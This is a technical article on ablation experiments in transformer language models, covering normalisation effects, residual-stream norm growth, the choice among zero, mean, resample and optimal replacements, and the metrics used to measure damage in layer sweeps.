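In the example, $S/S' = 5/3$ and $d_k = 0$, which gives the rise of two thirds. A smaller change in length can also raise a logit. If the ablation shortens the stream by 5%, $S/S'$ is about 1.053, and the rescaling adds 0.53 to a logit of 10. If the removed component had contributed 0.4 to that logit, losing its contribution subtracts only 0.42. The logit therefore rises by about 0.1, even though the removed component supported it.

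The rescaling applies to every logit, so the gaps between them widen and the model becomes more confident. This lowers the loss where the model's top-ranked token is correct and raises the loss where that token is wrong. GPT-2 Medium seems to use this mechanism during normal operation. Baroni and colleagues studied three neurons in its last MLP that have large output weights and shift all logits by about the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Fixing any of the three at its average value still increased the loss, because the neurons regulate the model's confidence by changing the length of the stream. The same intervention had no effect in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

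Interpretability researchers often hold the normalisation factor at its intact value, because this makes the logits an exact sum of contributions. Baroni and colleagues compared this approximation with each attention head's true direct effect in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was zero in the version of the model without LayerNorm, where the two calculations are algebraically the same.

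The same rescaling affects the input of every later sublayer, including those that don't use anything layer $k$ wrote. Later layers' updates will therefore almost always change somewhat, so a small change is weak evidence that a layer depends on layer $k$'s information.

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factors at their values from the intact model, so that the ablation can't affect the logits by changing those factors. In the two-entry example, freezing gives $(0.85, 0)$, so the first logit is correctly unchanged. But the normalised vector now has length 0.85, whereas RMSNorm with unit gains always returns vectors of length 1.41 in two dimensions. Layers that receive inputs normalised with frozen factors therefore get vectors of a length that never occurred in training.

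### How far the stream shrinks

Whether removing an update shortens the stream depends on its direction. Immediately after layer $k$,

$$\lVert x_{k-1} + u_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x_{k-1} \rVert^2 = 2\, x_{k-1}\cdot u_k + \lVert u_k \rVert^2 .$$

Removing an update shortens the stream if the right-hand side is positive, as it is for every update at right angles to the existing stream or partly aligned with it. Removal lengthens the stream only if the update points far enough against it. Some layers in Llama 3.1 70B may write such updates. Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half of the model write vectors with a negative cosine similarity to the stream, which they interpret as erasing information, while the layers after the middle tend to strengthen what is already there.

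Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating single attention heads changes the normalisation factor. In one experiment, they ran about a million tokens of training data through Pythia-160M, a small open model, and kept the 2% of tokens on which one last-layer head contributed most to the correct logit. Zero-ablating the head reduced the normalisation factor on all of these tokens. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced the factor on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the output from unrelated text reduced it on 90.66%.

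In an appendix, they measured another last-layer head of the same model without selecting tokens. Zeroing it changed the length of the stream more than the other two replacements did, typically shortening it by about 5%. Zeroing one head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small had an even stronger effect, but for another head in that layer, all three replacements changed the length by similar amounts.

These experiments are unusually easy to interpret in Pythia, because only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda found tokens on which zeroing such a head raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it, and in Pythia only normalisation could have caused this.

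### Stream norms grow with depth

A whole layer usually writes a larger update than a single head does, and adding that update tends to lengthen the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that even an update at right angles to the stream increases its length, so the stream grows unless updates systematically oppose it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates this growth by assuming that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The stream's expected squared length after $L$ layers is then $L$, so the next layer has to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to match the stream. After 64 layers, a vector of length 1 is about an eighth as long as the stream.

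The stream can grow much faster than this in trained models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured an increase of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, which multiplies the stream's length by almost five. An update at right angles to the stream would need to be 30% as long as the stream to produce this growth. They found that the updates were too small for that, so the updates must be partly aligned with the stream. Skipping one of these layers gives the next layer a stream roughly 4% shorter than usual.

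Because the residual stream grows with depth, removing an early update changes the next layer's input proportionally more than removing a late update of the same length. For example, removing an update of length 5 changes that input by about a twentieth when the stream has length 100, but by about a hundredth when it has length 500. Both updates are the same size relative to the final stream, so depth alone doesn't make either one's direct effect larger. In GPT-2 XL, the updates also grow with depth, so late layers contribute a larger share of the final stream. Early layers contribute little of it, so heavy damage from removing one probably comes mostly from how later layers respond to the change.

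The growth pattern depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the updates were a fairly steady fraction of the stream through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. They point out that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages later layers from writing longer vectors to match the stream's growth. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, Heimersheim and Turner saw the stream get shorter over part of the depth. Newer designs deliberately limit the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several, including LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies each block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{l+1}$, so deeper layers get smaller inputs.

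The first token position is often an exception to these averages. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the stream there jumps in length from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, close to ten times the typical length at other positions. The vector that layer 3 adds must therefore be at least 3,100 long, about six times the length of the stream it joins. Zero-ablating the layer removes this vector, and the change spreads to other positions because many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token. An average of stream lengths over a short prompt would mostly reflect the first position, so the experimenter should report that position separately.

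### Sequential and parallel blocks

Skipping a whole layer has the same immediate result in any pre-norm transformer, but removing only its attention sublayer does not. In the sequential blocks described so far, the MLP reads the stream after the attention output has joined it. In a parallel block, such as those in the Pythia models, both sublayers read the same stream:

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{l-1}))$$

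Suppose the stream entering the block is $(3, 0)$ and attention writes $a_l = (0, 4)$. In a sequential block, the MLP normally receives a vector in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Ablating attention changes that direction to $(1, 0)$ and changes the MLP's output from $m_l$ to some $m_l'$. The block's output therefore changes by $-a_l + (m_l' - m_l)$, which includes the response of the MLP in the same layer. In a parallel block, the MLP receives a vector in the direction $(1, 0)$ with or without the ablation, so the block's output changes by exactly $-a_l$.

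Attention sweeps on Llama and Pythia therefore measure different things. To remove only $a_l$ from a sequential block, the experimenter can record $m_l$ in the intact run and use a second hook to return that value in the ablated run. Ablating only the MLP doesn't raise this problem, because in both designs the attention sublayer's input doesn't depend on the same block's MLP output.

The hook's position inside the sublayer also matters because of the output biases. Zeroing an MLP's neurons leaves its output bias in the stream, and zeroing the attention heads before the projection leaves the attention bias. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention bias in GPT-2 XL is mostly negligible compared with the sublayer's output, except in the final layers. A sweep that leaves the biases in place would therefore differ most from a true zero-ablation at the end of the model.

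Ablating part of a sublayer is harder in models that normalise the sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, as the Peri-Norm design does. Suppose one group of heads writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(0, 4)$. The normalisation scales their sum to a fixed length. If we zero the second group before this step, the normalisation scales the remaining $(3, 0)$ to that same length, so the first group's contribution to the stream grows by two thirds. The hook can avoid this by reusing the normalisation factor from the intact run. Zeroing the entire sublayer is simpler with RMSNorm, which returns zeros when it receives zeros, but LayerNorm still returns its bias.

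### Skipped layers in Qwen and zeroed paths in Falcon

Hybrid models combine ordinary attention with less compute-intensive ways of moving information between positions, such as linear attention or state-space models (SSMs), which carry a running summary of the text forward. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) zero-ablated these components in two small hybrids. Of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 use linear attention and six use full attention. Each of the 36 blocks in Falcon-H1-0.5B runs an SSM path and an attention path in parallel.

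Because the architectures differ, the hook removed different components in each model. In Qwen, it skipped whole layers, removing both the attention mechanism and the feed-forward network in each. In Falcon, it zeroed one path and left the other path and the feed-forward network running. Removing all full attention raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.6 to 625 in Qwen, but only from 5.6 to 17.7 in Falcon. The larger increase may not mean that Qwen depends far more on attention, because Qwen also lost a quarter of its feed-forward networks while Falcon lost none. Borobia and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of the effects across the two models. Zeroing only the attention output in Qwen's six layers would have matched the Falcon intervention more closely.

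Borobia and colleagues mainly make comparisons within one model, between removing targeted layers and removing the same number of randomly chosen layers. In Qwen, removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, about 66 times the figure for removing the six full-attention layers. That ratio depends on a single trial, the only one whose random set included the first layer, which had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, below the 625 from removing the full-attention layers. The paper reports this breakdown and urges caution, but its table still lists the factor of 66 as a measure of redundancy.

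The first layer's update was also unusually large, at 1.98 times the length of the stream that entered it, compared with an average between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other layers. Across Qwen's layers, this relative size correlated with the fall in accuracy after ablation ($r = 0.55$). The correlation was weaker for Falcon ($r = 0.27$), where the size was measured for the whole block but the ablation removed only one path. A correlation over 24 layers with such an extreme value may depend heavily on that one layer, so relative update size is at best a rough guide to damage.

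### States that training did not produce

Rushing and Nanda describe ablation as taking the model "off-distribution", meaning that no input text may be able to produce the resulting activations. When layer $k$ is skipped, layer $k+1$ receives $x_{k-1}$. Ordinary text does produce this vector, but at the input to layer $k$, and layer $k+1$ was trained on streams that already contained $u_k$. How unusual the new input is depends largely on how much $u_k$ normally changes the stream. If the update is small, the streams before and after the layer are similar. Skipping Qwen3.5's first layer changes the next layer's input much more, because the first layer's update normally dominates that input. Models trained with layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training, are an exception because their later layers were trained on such inputs.

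The departure continues beyond the next layer. Later streams combine unchanged updates from before layer $k$ with altered updates from after it, and this combination can be abnormal even if every part looks normal. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from its centre. They also measured three common interventions on language models, none of them zero-ablation, and found that each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

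Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence, a shift in directions that don't affect the later layers, from pernicious divergence, which activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. In the pernicious case, the output no longer reflects the model's normal mechanism. They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. Suppose zero-ablating a layer raises the loss by 0.4 nats. The model does perform 0.4 nats worse with the layer skipped, however strange the later activations become. But it would be false to say that the layer supplies information worth 0.4 nats if some of the increase comes from later layers working poorly on an unfamiliar residual stream.

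The altered stream's distance from natural ones doesn't settle which case applies. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate after an intervention, so switching them off revealed which interventions had relied on them. Among interventions that produced the intended answer, two standard distance measures poorly identified those that used a planted pathway. On a pronoun task the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the interventions that used a planted pathway tended, if anything, to lie closer to the natural activations.

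A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while forcing every later MLP neuron to stay within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal ranges. On the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within range and only their combination was abnormal.

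Liu and Chen tested only interventions that change an answer, but an experimenter could adapt the test to zero-ablation by forcing later neurons into their normal ranges during the ablated run. If much of the damage disappears, later layers were probably reacting to the unfamiliar stream. If the damage remains, abnormal combinations of values that are each in range could still be responsible.

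## Choosing what to put in place of the removed output

A hook can replace a layer's update with zeros or with any other vector unrelated to the current text, and the measured damage can vary several-fold depending on the choice.

### The constant part and the part that varies

Across many inputs, a layer's update at a given position has an average, $\mu_l$. On any one input $x$ it departs from that average by a deviation $\delta_l(x)$:

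$$u_l(x) = \mu_l + \delta_l(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this split to compare two ways of ablating attention heads. Zero-ablation removes both the mean $\mu_l$ and the deviation from it. Mean ablation replaces the update with $\mu_l$, so it removes only the deviation. Because $\mu_l$ is the same for every input, all of the update's information about a particular input is in the deviation.

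Suppose a layer writes $(10, 1)$ on half of all inputs and $(10, -1)$ on the other half. The mean is $(10, 0)$, and the deviation from it is $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$. Zero-ablation removes a vector of length about 10, while mean ablation removes a vector of length 1. Both erase the information about which half the input belongs to.

The squared lengths of the two parts add up when averaged over inputs:

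$$\mathbb{E}\lVert u_l\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_l\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \delta_l\rVert^2$$

The share $\lVert \mu_l\rVert^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert u_l\rVert^2$ takes little compute and is useful to know before a sweep. If it is close to 0, zero and mean ablation write nearly the same vector and should cause similar damage. In the example it is 100/101, so the two ablations are very different interventions.

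### Four replacements

The hook makes the layer's output $x_{l-1} + r$, where $r$ is whatever replaces the update. In the PyTorch listing for skipping a layer, this means returning `x_in + r` instead of `x_in`. In the table, $D$ is a reference set of texts, $M(x)$ denotes the intact model's predictions, $M_a(x)$ denotes its predictions when the update is fixed at the vector $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that compares the two.

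| Replacement | $r$ | Question | Reference data | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the model do without the layer? | None | None |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[u_l(x')]$ | How much does the model need what varies across $D$? | Texts that share whatever should stay constant | One pass over $D$ |
| Resample | $u_l(x')$, with $x'$ drawn from $D$ | What happens if the layer responds to a different text? | Texts aligned with $x$, position by position | Updates from other texts, averaged over several draws |
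| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))$ | How well can the model do if the update ignores the input? | Texts from the task, some held out for testing | Gradient descent for each component |

The results of **mean ablation** depend on the reference set $D$. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference set. If $D$ contains only addition problems in one fixed wording, the mean still includes whatever the layer writes for addition and for that wording, so the damage reflects only the loss of information about the particular numbers. If $D$ is general web text, the model also loses the layer's signal that the text is an addition problem.

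The experimenter also has to decide whether to average each position separately. For example, Baroni and colleagues observed a huge first-token vector in GPT-2 Medium. Its length is about 3,100, but averaging over all positions of 512-token texts shrinks it to about 6. Using that average would therefore remove almost all of the vector from the first position, as zero-ablation does. A separate mean for the first position keeps whatever part of the vector is the same in every text.

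**Resample ablation** uses an update that the layer produced for another text, so the vector has a normal length and combination of entries. For a single layer, this doesn't require a second run if the batch holds unrelated texts of equal length. The hook can compute the updates as output minus input and shift them by one row with `torch.roll`, so each text receives its neighbour's update. When the experimenter ablates several layers together, the earlier ablations alter the updates that later layers produce, so the replacement updates have to come from a recorded intact run.

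A resampled update also inserts information about the wrong text. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two sources of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component computed about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement leads later layers to treat the input as a different one, or to behave in a way that no training input produced. A resampled update is the clearest case of the first kind of spoofing.

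Some experimenters reduce this by choosing an $x'$ that matches $x$ except for one detail, such as the names in a sentence. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. It gives the most specific result, but experimenters have to design the pairs for each task, and the replacement still contains the information the two texts share.

Li and Janson propose **optimal ablation**, which fixes the update at the vector $a$ that minimizes the expected loss $g(a)$. The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's rather than with the correct answers. No replacement that is independent of the input $x$ does less damage. Zero and mean ablation each fix the update at one particular vector, so their expected losses are values of $g$ and can't be lower than its minimum. Resampling draws a random vector independent of $x$, so its expected loss is an average of $g(a)$ over the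 draws, which can't be lower than the minimum either.

There is no formula for the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by stochastic gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed. The search may not reach the true minimum, so the damage it finds is an upper bound on the smallest possible damage. The search also minimises only one chosen loss, so the constant it finds may not give the smallest fall in accuracy. The best constant for one layer depends on which other layers are missing, so the experimenter must repeat the search for every combination.

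Another drawback of fitting is that gradient descent can converge on a vector that the layer never outputs. If every answer in a task is a two-digit year, for example, the fitted vector can push the model towards two-digit years in general and make up for damage that any ordinary output of the layer would leave. The optimal damage is then low partly because the experimenter has trained the vector to compensate for the missing output on that task. Testing on held-out texts guards against overfitting to particular prompts, but it doesn't rule out this kind of compensation.

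### The case against zero

A later layer can depend on a constant that says nothing about the input. Suppose earlier layers have stored a useful value $t$, either 1 or −1, in the second coordinate of the stream, and have left the first coordinate at 0. Layer $k$ adds 10 to the first coordinate on every input. A neuron in a later MLP then computes

$$\max(0,\; c_1 + c_2 - 10),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two coordinates, ignoring normalisation. In the intact model, the neuron outputs 1 when $t = 1$ and 0 when $t = -1$. With layer $k$ zeroed, it outputs 0 in both cases. The value $t$ is still in the stream, but the neuron no longer responds to it. Mean ablation changes nothing here, which is the right result if the question is whether layer $k$ supplies information.

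Zero is also arbitrary in a stricter sense, because two models that make identical predictions on every text can show different damage when the same head is zeroed. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a learned bias to its value vectors. A head's attention weights sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to the residual stream on every input. Moving that vector from the head to the output bias of the attention sublayer leaves every prediction unchanged, but zeroing the head no longer removes it. Mean, resample and optimal ablation give the same damage before and after the move.

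Zero may also be an unusual value for the component. Miller and colleagues list this among the reasons to prefer mean or resample ablation, which keep the model closer to its usual activations. This only partly helps, because a normal value can still form an abnormal combination with the other activations. The mean can also be atypical: if a neuron's activations cluster around −3 and 3, their average is 0, a value the neuron rarely takes.

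### The case for zero

The objection that zero is an arbitrary replacement value is weaker for a whole layer than for a head, because skipping a layer gives exactly the model an engineer would get by deleting it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, distinguish between zero and mean ablation when they prune GPT-2 Small. A component can be deleted if zero-ablating it does little harm. If only mean ablation does little harm, the component must be replaced with a bias vector, which takes very little storage. A similar test in depth pruning is also based on leaving a bias vector in place of what is removed.

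Replacing the output with zeros also requires no reference set, and a good one may not exist for free-form text. Park and colleagues studied attention heads in models that solve competition mathematics by writing long chains of reasoning. Their prompts differed in length and content, and the same token position could fall in different phases of a solution, so an average over such positions has no clear meaning.

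Park and colleagues first tried mean ablation in a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). They compared five heads chosen by analyzing which components were active in the reasoning model with a matched set from the base model. Mean-ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation hardly distinguished the groups, they used zero-ablation in the main experiments to test what happens when a group of heads is completely switched off.

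Zero-ablation did separate the groups. In the main experiment on AMC, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads, to 53.0 without the base-model heads, and to 0 without a group of heads linked to trivia questions. But a larger difference between groups doesn't make zero-ablation more accurate. The first two groups may supply about equally useful information, as the pilot suggested, and differ mainly in how much later layers depend on the constant part of their output. Removing the base-model heads also did more harm than removing the reasoning heads, which is the opposite of what their names suggest. Park and colleagues therefore read large damage only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, and leave resample and optimal ablation to future work.

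Zero would be a fair neutral value if the model's training had included it. Li and Janson explain that dropout can teach later layers to treat a zero as missing information. But ordinary dropout zeroes scattered entries, so it prepares a model poorly for losing an entire update. Li and Janson add that training with dropout rewards redundancy, since the model must perform well with random parts missing. The damage from ablation then measures lost information more accurately, but it is harder to trace a behaviour to any one component.

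### How much the choice changes the result

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024), an early comparison, found little difference between replacing neurons' values with zero and with the mean. The researchers ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, the individual entries of the heads' outputs before the output projection. They increased the fraction ablated in steps of 10% and repeated this with three random seeds. They also tested resampling and each neuron's most common value, which they call peak ablation.

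Ablating half the attention neurons of Mistral 7B raised the loss from 1.89 to 2.49 with zeros, 2.43 with means and 2.35 with peaks. Resampling raised it to between 4.52 and 5.88. In an image model, zero, mean and peak ablation gave accuracies within one percentage point of one another. The order changed in the text model RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons ablated, where zero ablation gave better accuracy than mean or peak ablation.

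Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the similarity to most of these neurons having activations centred on zero, which puts all three constants close together. This also helps explain the result for resampling. If $V = \mathbb{E}\lVert \delta_l\rVert^2$, the average squared change that each method makes to the stream is $\lVert\mu_l\rVert^2 + V$ for zero, $V$ for the mean and $2V$ for resampling from the same distribution. When $\mu_l$ is near zero, resampling therefore makes about twice the squared change that zero or the mean does. The resampled values in this study also came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which made them a harsher replacement than outputs from ordinary text.

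Li and Janson found much larger differences when they ablated one component at a time. They tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a standard task in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name and leaves the model to supply the other. They measured damage as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero-ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

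By Li and Janson's argument, about 89% of the median component's zero-ablation damage therefore comes from spoofing, since replacing the output with a constant that is no more informative about the input than zero avoids that much of the damage. But the median component does little for this task, as an earlier analysis attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. The 89% figure mainly describes components whose ablation probably did little damage, and it may be quite different for the few that matter for the task.

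The ranking of components is more useful to someone running a sweep. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant. On this task, switching from zero to the mean gave most of the improvement and required no fitting.

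They also fitted constants to whole attention sublayers in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token position, they replaced the output of every attention sublayer after a chosen layer with these constants and left the MLPs running. When the chosen layer was around 35 or later, the divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's was less than 0.01. A constant can evidently replace most of what the attention sublayers after that point contribute at the last position.

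### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared zero, mean and resample ablation in two opposite experiments on the same components of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture. Oskin divided the model into 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head, and ranked them by their signed contribution to the logit of the predicted token. At the median, about 53 components account for 90% of the net total.

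| Experiment | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identified components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only those components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When Oskin removed the identified components, the results of the three replacement methods differed by at most seven points. These components had contributed heavily to the predicted token, and every replacement removes that contribution. When Oskin kept the components and replaced everything else at that position, the prediction stayed the same in a third of cases with zeros and almost never with the other two methods.

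Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model writes at a position pushes against the predicted token. In this model, the opposing contributions are a median of twenty times the net total. Zeroing everything outside the chosen set removes this opposition, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

Cancellation complicates that account, because the supporting and opposing contributions of the components outside the set almost balance. If the set carries 90% of the net total, the components outside it add up to a small positive amount. Simple addition then predicts that removing them will lower the logit slightly, so any rise must come from normalisation or from the remaining components recomputing their outputs. Support for rival tokens probably matters too, because zeroing removes it, whereas a resampled background brings in the components that would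 have produced some other text's next token. Oskin found that in 12% of cases the model gave the same token even with every component at the position zeroed, which shows that an empty background gives rival tokens little support.

Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that preserves a prediction, first replacing the updates from all other components with zeros, then with a fixed linear function of the stream each layer receives. That function accounts for roughly three quarters of what a layer adds in this model. The median set size was 16 components with zeros and 18 with the linear function, and this similarity gave Oskin some reassurance about small sufficient sets. The linear replacement still depends on the input, so it isn't a full ablation, and Oskin excluded the quarter of predictions that the linear function got right by itself.

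The choice of replacement also affects results when most of a model is replaced. Li and Janson's experiments show this with circuits, which are sets of connections between components that are meant to reproduce a behaviour. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less damage than the best one under mean ablation and 88% less than the best one under resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that such scores reflect the researchers' choice of method as well as the circuit. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

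A layer sweep is an experiment of the first kind, since it removes one layer and leaves the others running. Different replacements may still agree less closely than Oskin found, because Oskin removed the strongest contributors and counted only whether the top prediction changed, which misses most small differences. A sweep also covers weak layers and usually measures loss, so it is closer to Li and Janson's single-component test. As the experimenter removes more layers at once, the sweep gradually becomes an experiment of the second kind, where the choice of replacement can determine the result.

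### Picking a value and checking it against a second

The replacement should depend on the claim being tested. Zero is the right value for claims about whether a model can run without a layer, including those about pruning and layer skipping. Mean ablation suits the claim that a layer supplies information about the input, with a separate mean for each position if the prompts share a template, or at least for the first token if they don't. If the claim concerns one detail of a templated prompt, the replacement should come from a matched prompt that differs only in that detail. Optimal ablation makes sense when a few components matter enough to justify fitting and testing a constant for each.

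For a layer sweep, a practical default is to run zero and the mean on the same inputs with the same metric, and to report both. The mean adds only one pass over the reference set and a second sweep. The difference between the two damages is the effect of also removing the constant part once the deviation has gone:

$$\mathrm{damage}_{\text{zero}} = \mathrm{damage}_{\text{mean}} + (\mathrm{damage}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{damage}_{\text{mean}})$$

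If zeroing a layer raises the loss by 0.40 nats and mean ablation raises it by only 0.05, most of the damage from zeroing comes from removing the layer's average output. If the figures are 0.40 and 0.36, the result depends little on which replacement is used. If mean ablation raises the loss much more than zeroing does, this suggests that the average is a poor replacement, perhaps because the layer's updates fall into separate clusters or the reference texts differ from the test texts. Resampling outputs from the test texts can help distinguish these two causes.

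Even if replacing a layer's output with zero and with the mean gives similar results, the damage may come only from the size of the change. Ruling that out requires a size-matched null. The report of a sweep should state which reference texts were used to compute the mean, how many there were, and whether the mean was computed separately for each position. It should also give the rank correlation between the layer orderings under zero and mean replacement. If a layer is near the top of one ordering and near the bottom of the other, any statement about its importance has to name the replacement value.

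## Choosing inputs, metrics and controls

The results of a layer sweep depend on the input texts, the metric computed from the model's output, and the controls used for comparison. It is best to choose all three before the first ablated run, so that the results can't influence the choice.

### Which texts, and how the model answers them

Nepal and colleagues found that removing a critical layer cut accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10–30%, so a sweep on trivia alone would have understated the damage from removing some layers. They interpret the difference as a sign that mathematical reasoning happens in specific layers, but answer length may explain part of it. Models usually work through a mathematics problem over many tokens, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If an ablation gives each token an independent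 2% chance of a fatal error, a one-token answer has a 98% chance of avoiding one, while a 50-token solution has only a 36% chance.

The scoring method can change which layers appear important, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers, the damage came mostly from removing the earliest layers. When the model wrote its answer instead, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. They conclude that the first method, likelihood scoring, underestimates how fragile a pruned model is.

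That conclusion is useful to someone who wants to deploy the model. Written answers are harder to interpret when the question is what a layer contributes, because an ablated model that makes one mistake continues from it. The model may also give a correct answer in a format that the scoring script doesn't recognise. Scoring both models on the intact model's written answer avoids both problems.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends writing any such score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. For example, a report might say that zeroing layer 12's update at every position raises the loss by an average of 0.4 nats on 512-token passages of English Wikipedia. The figure may differ for code or short prompts.

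A second set of texts helps show why a layer matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a layer would damage the answer whether the layer handles English, statements about places or this particular landmark. Texts that share the language and format but don't need the ability under study can separate these explanations.

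### What each metric registers

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the intact model gives them logits of 4, 2 and 0. The correct token is A. The table compares three ablations. Ranks start at 0, so accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct token has rank 0.

| Result of the ablation | Logits (A, B, C) | Rank of A | Fall in log-probability of A | Fall in logit difference, A − B | KL divergence |
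|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logits halve | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| B overtakes A | 2, 2.5, 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| C overtakes A | 2, 0, 3 | 1 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.13 |

Measured by accuracy, the first ablation looks harmless because A is still the top answer. In a sweep, where many layers may each contribute a little, accuracy can show no effect for most of them and attribute the whole effect to the one whose removal happens to change the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous metrics for exploring a model, but accept accuracy for confirming a result, since whether the model answers correctly is often what matters.

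The raw probability of the correct token is continuous, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the correct answer. They altered a name in each prompt so that the correct answer's probability fell to 0.03, and then restored one attention head's original output at a time. A harmful head could lower the probability by at most 0.03, and their detection threshold was a fall of about 0.027, so probability missed a harmful head that logit difference detected. In a sweep on an intact model, the limit applies to increases. If the correct token already has a probability of 0.97, removing a layer that opposes it can add at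 most 0.03.

The log-probability of the correct token is the usual metric for running text, since its negative average is the loss. It barely changes once the probability is close to 1, and it doesn't show whether the correct token's logit fell or the logits of other tokens rose.

Logit difference suits tasks with a natural wrong answer, such as the other name in a sentence about two people. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on such a task, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. But logit difference can miss a severe failure, as in the last row of the table, because it ignores token C. A broken model can also produce a small logit difference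 because it no longer favours either name. Checking the two log-probabilities separately will reveal this.

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and needs no correct answer. It is never negative, so it can't show an improvement, and it counts changes unrelated to the task. If the intact model's probabilities were exactly right, KL divergence would equal the expected rise in loss. This may explain why *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) found that KL divergence and perplexity performed similarly as scores for choosing layers to patch, while cosine similarity did worse.

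The correct token's rank is useful because rescaling all the logits doesn't change it, and removing a layer often rescales them through the final normalisation. If the token's log-probability falls but its rank stays the same, the ablation has probably changed the model's confidence rather than its ordering of the candidates. Rank can miss smaller changes, since a token that stays on top has rank 0 however small its lead becomes.

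Extra metrics take little compute once the forward pass is done. Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

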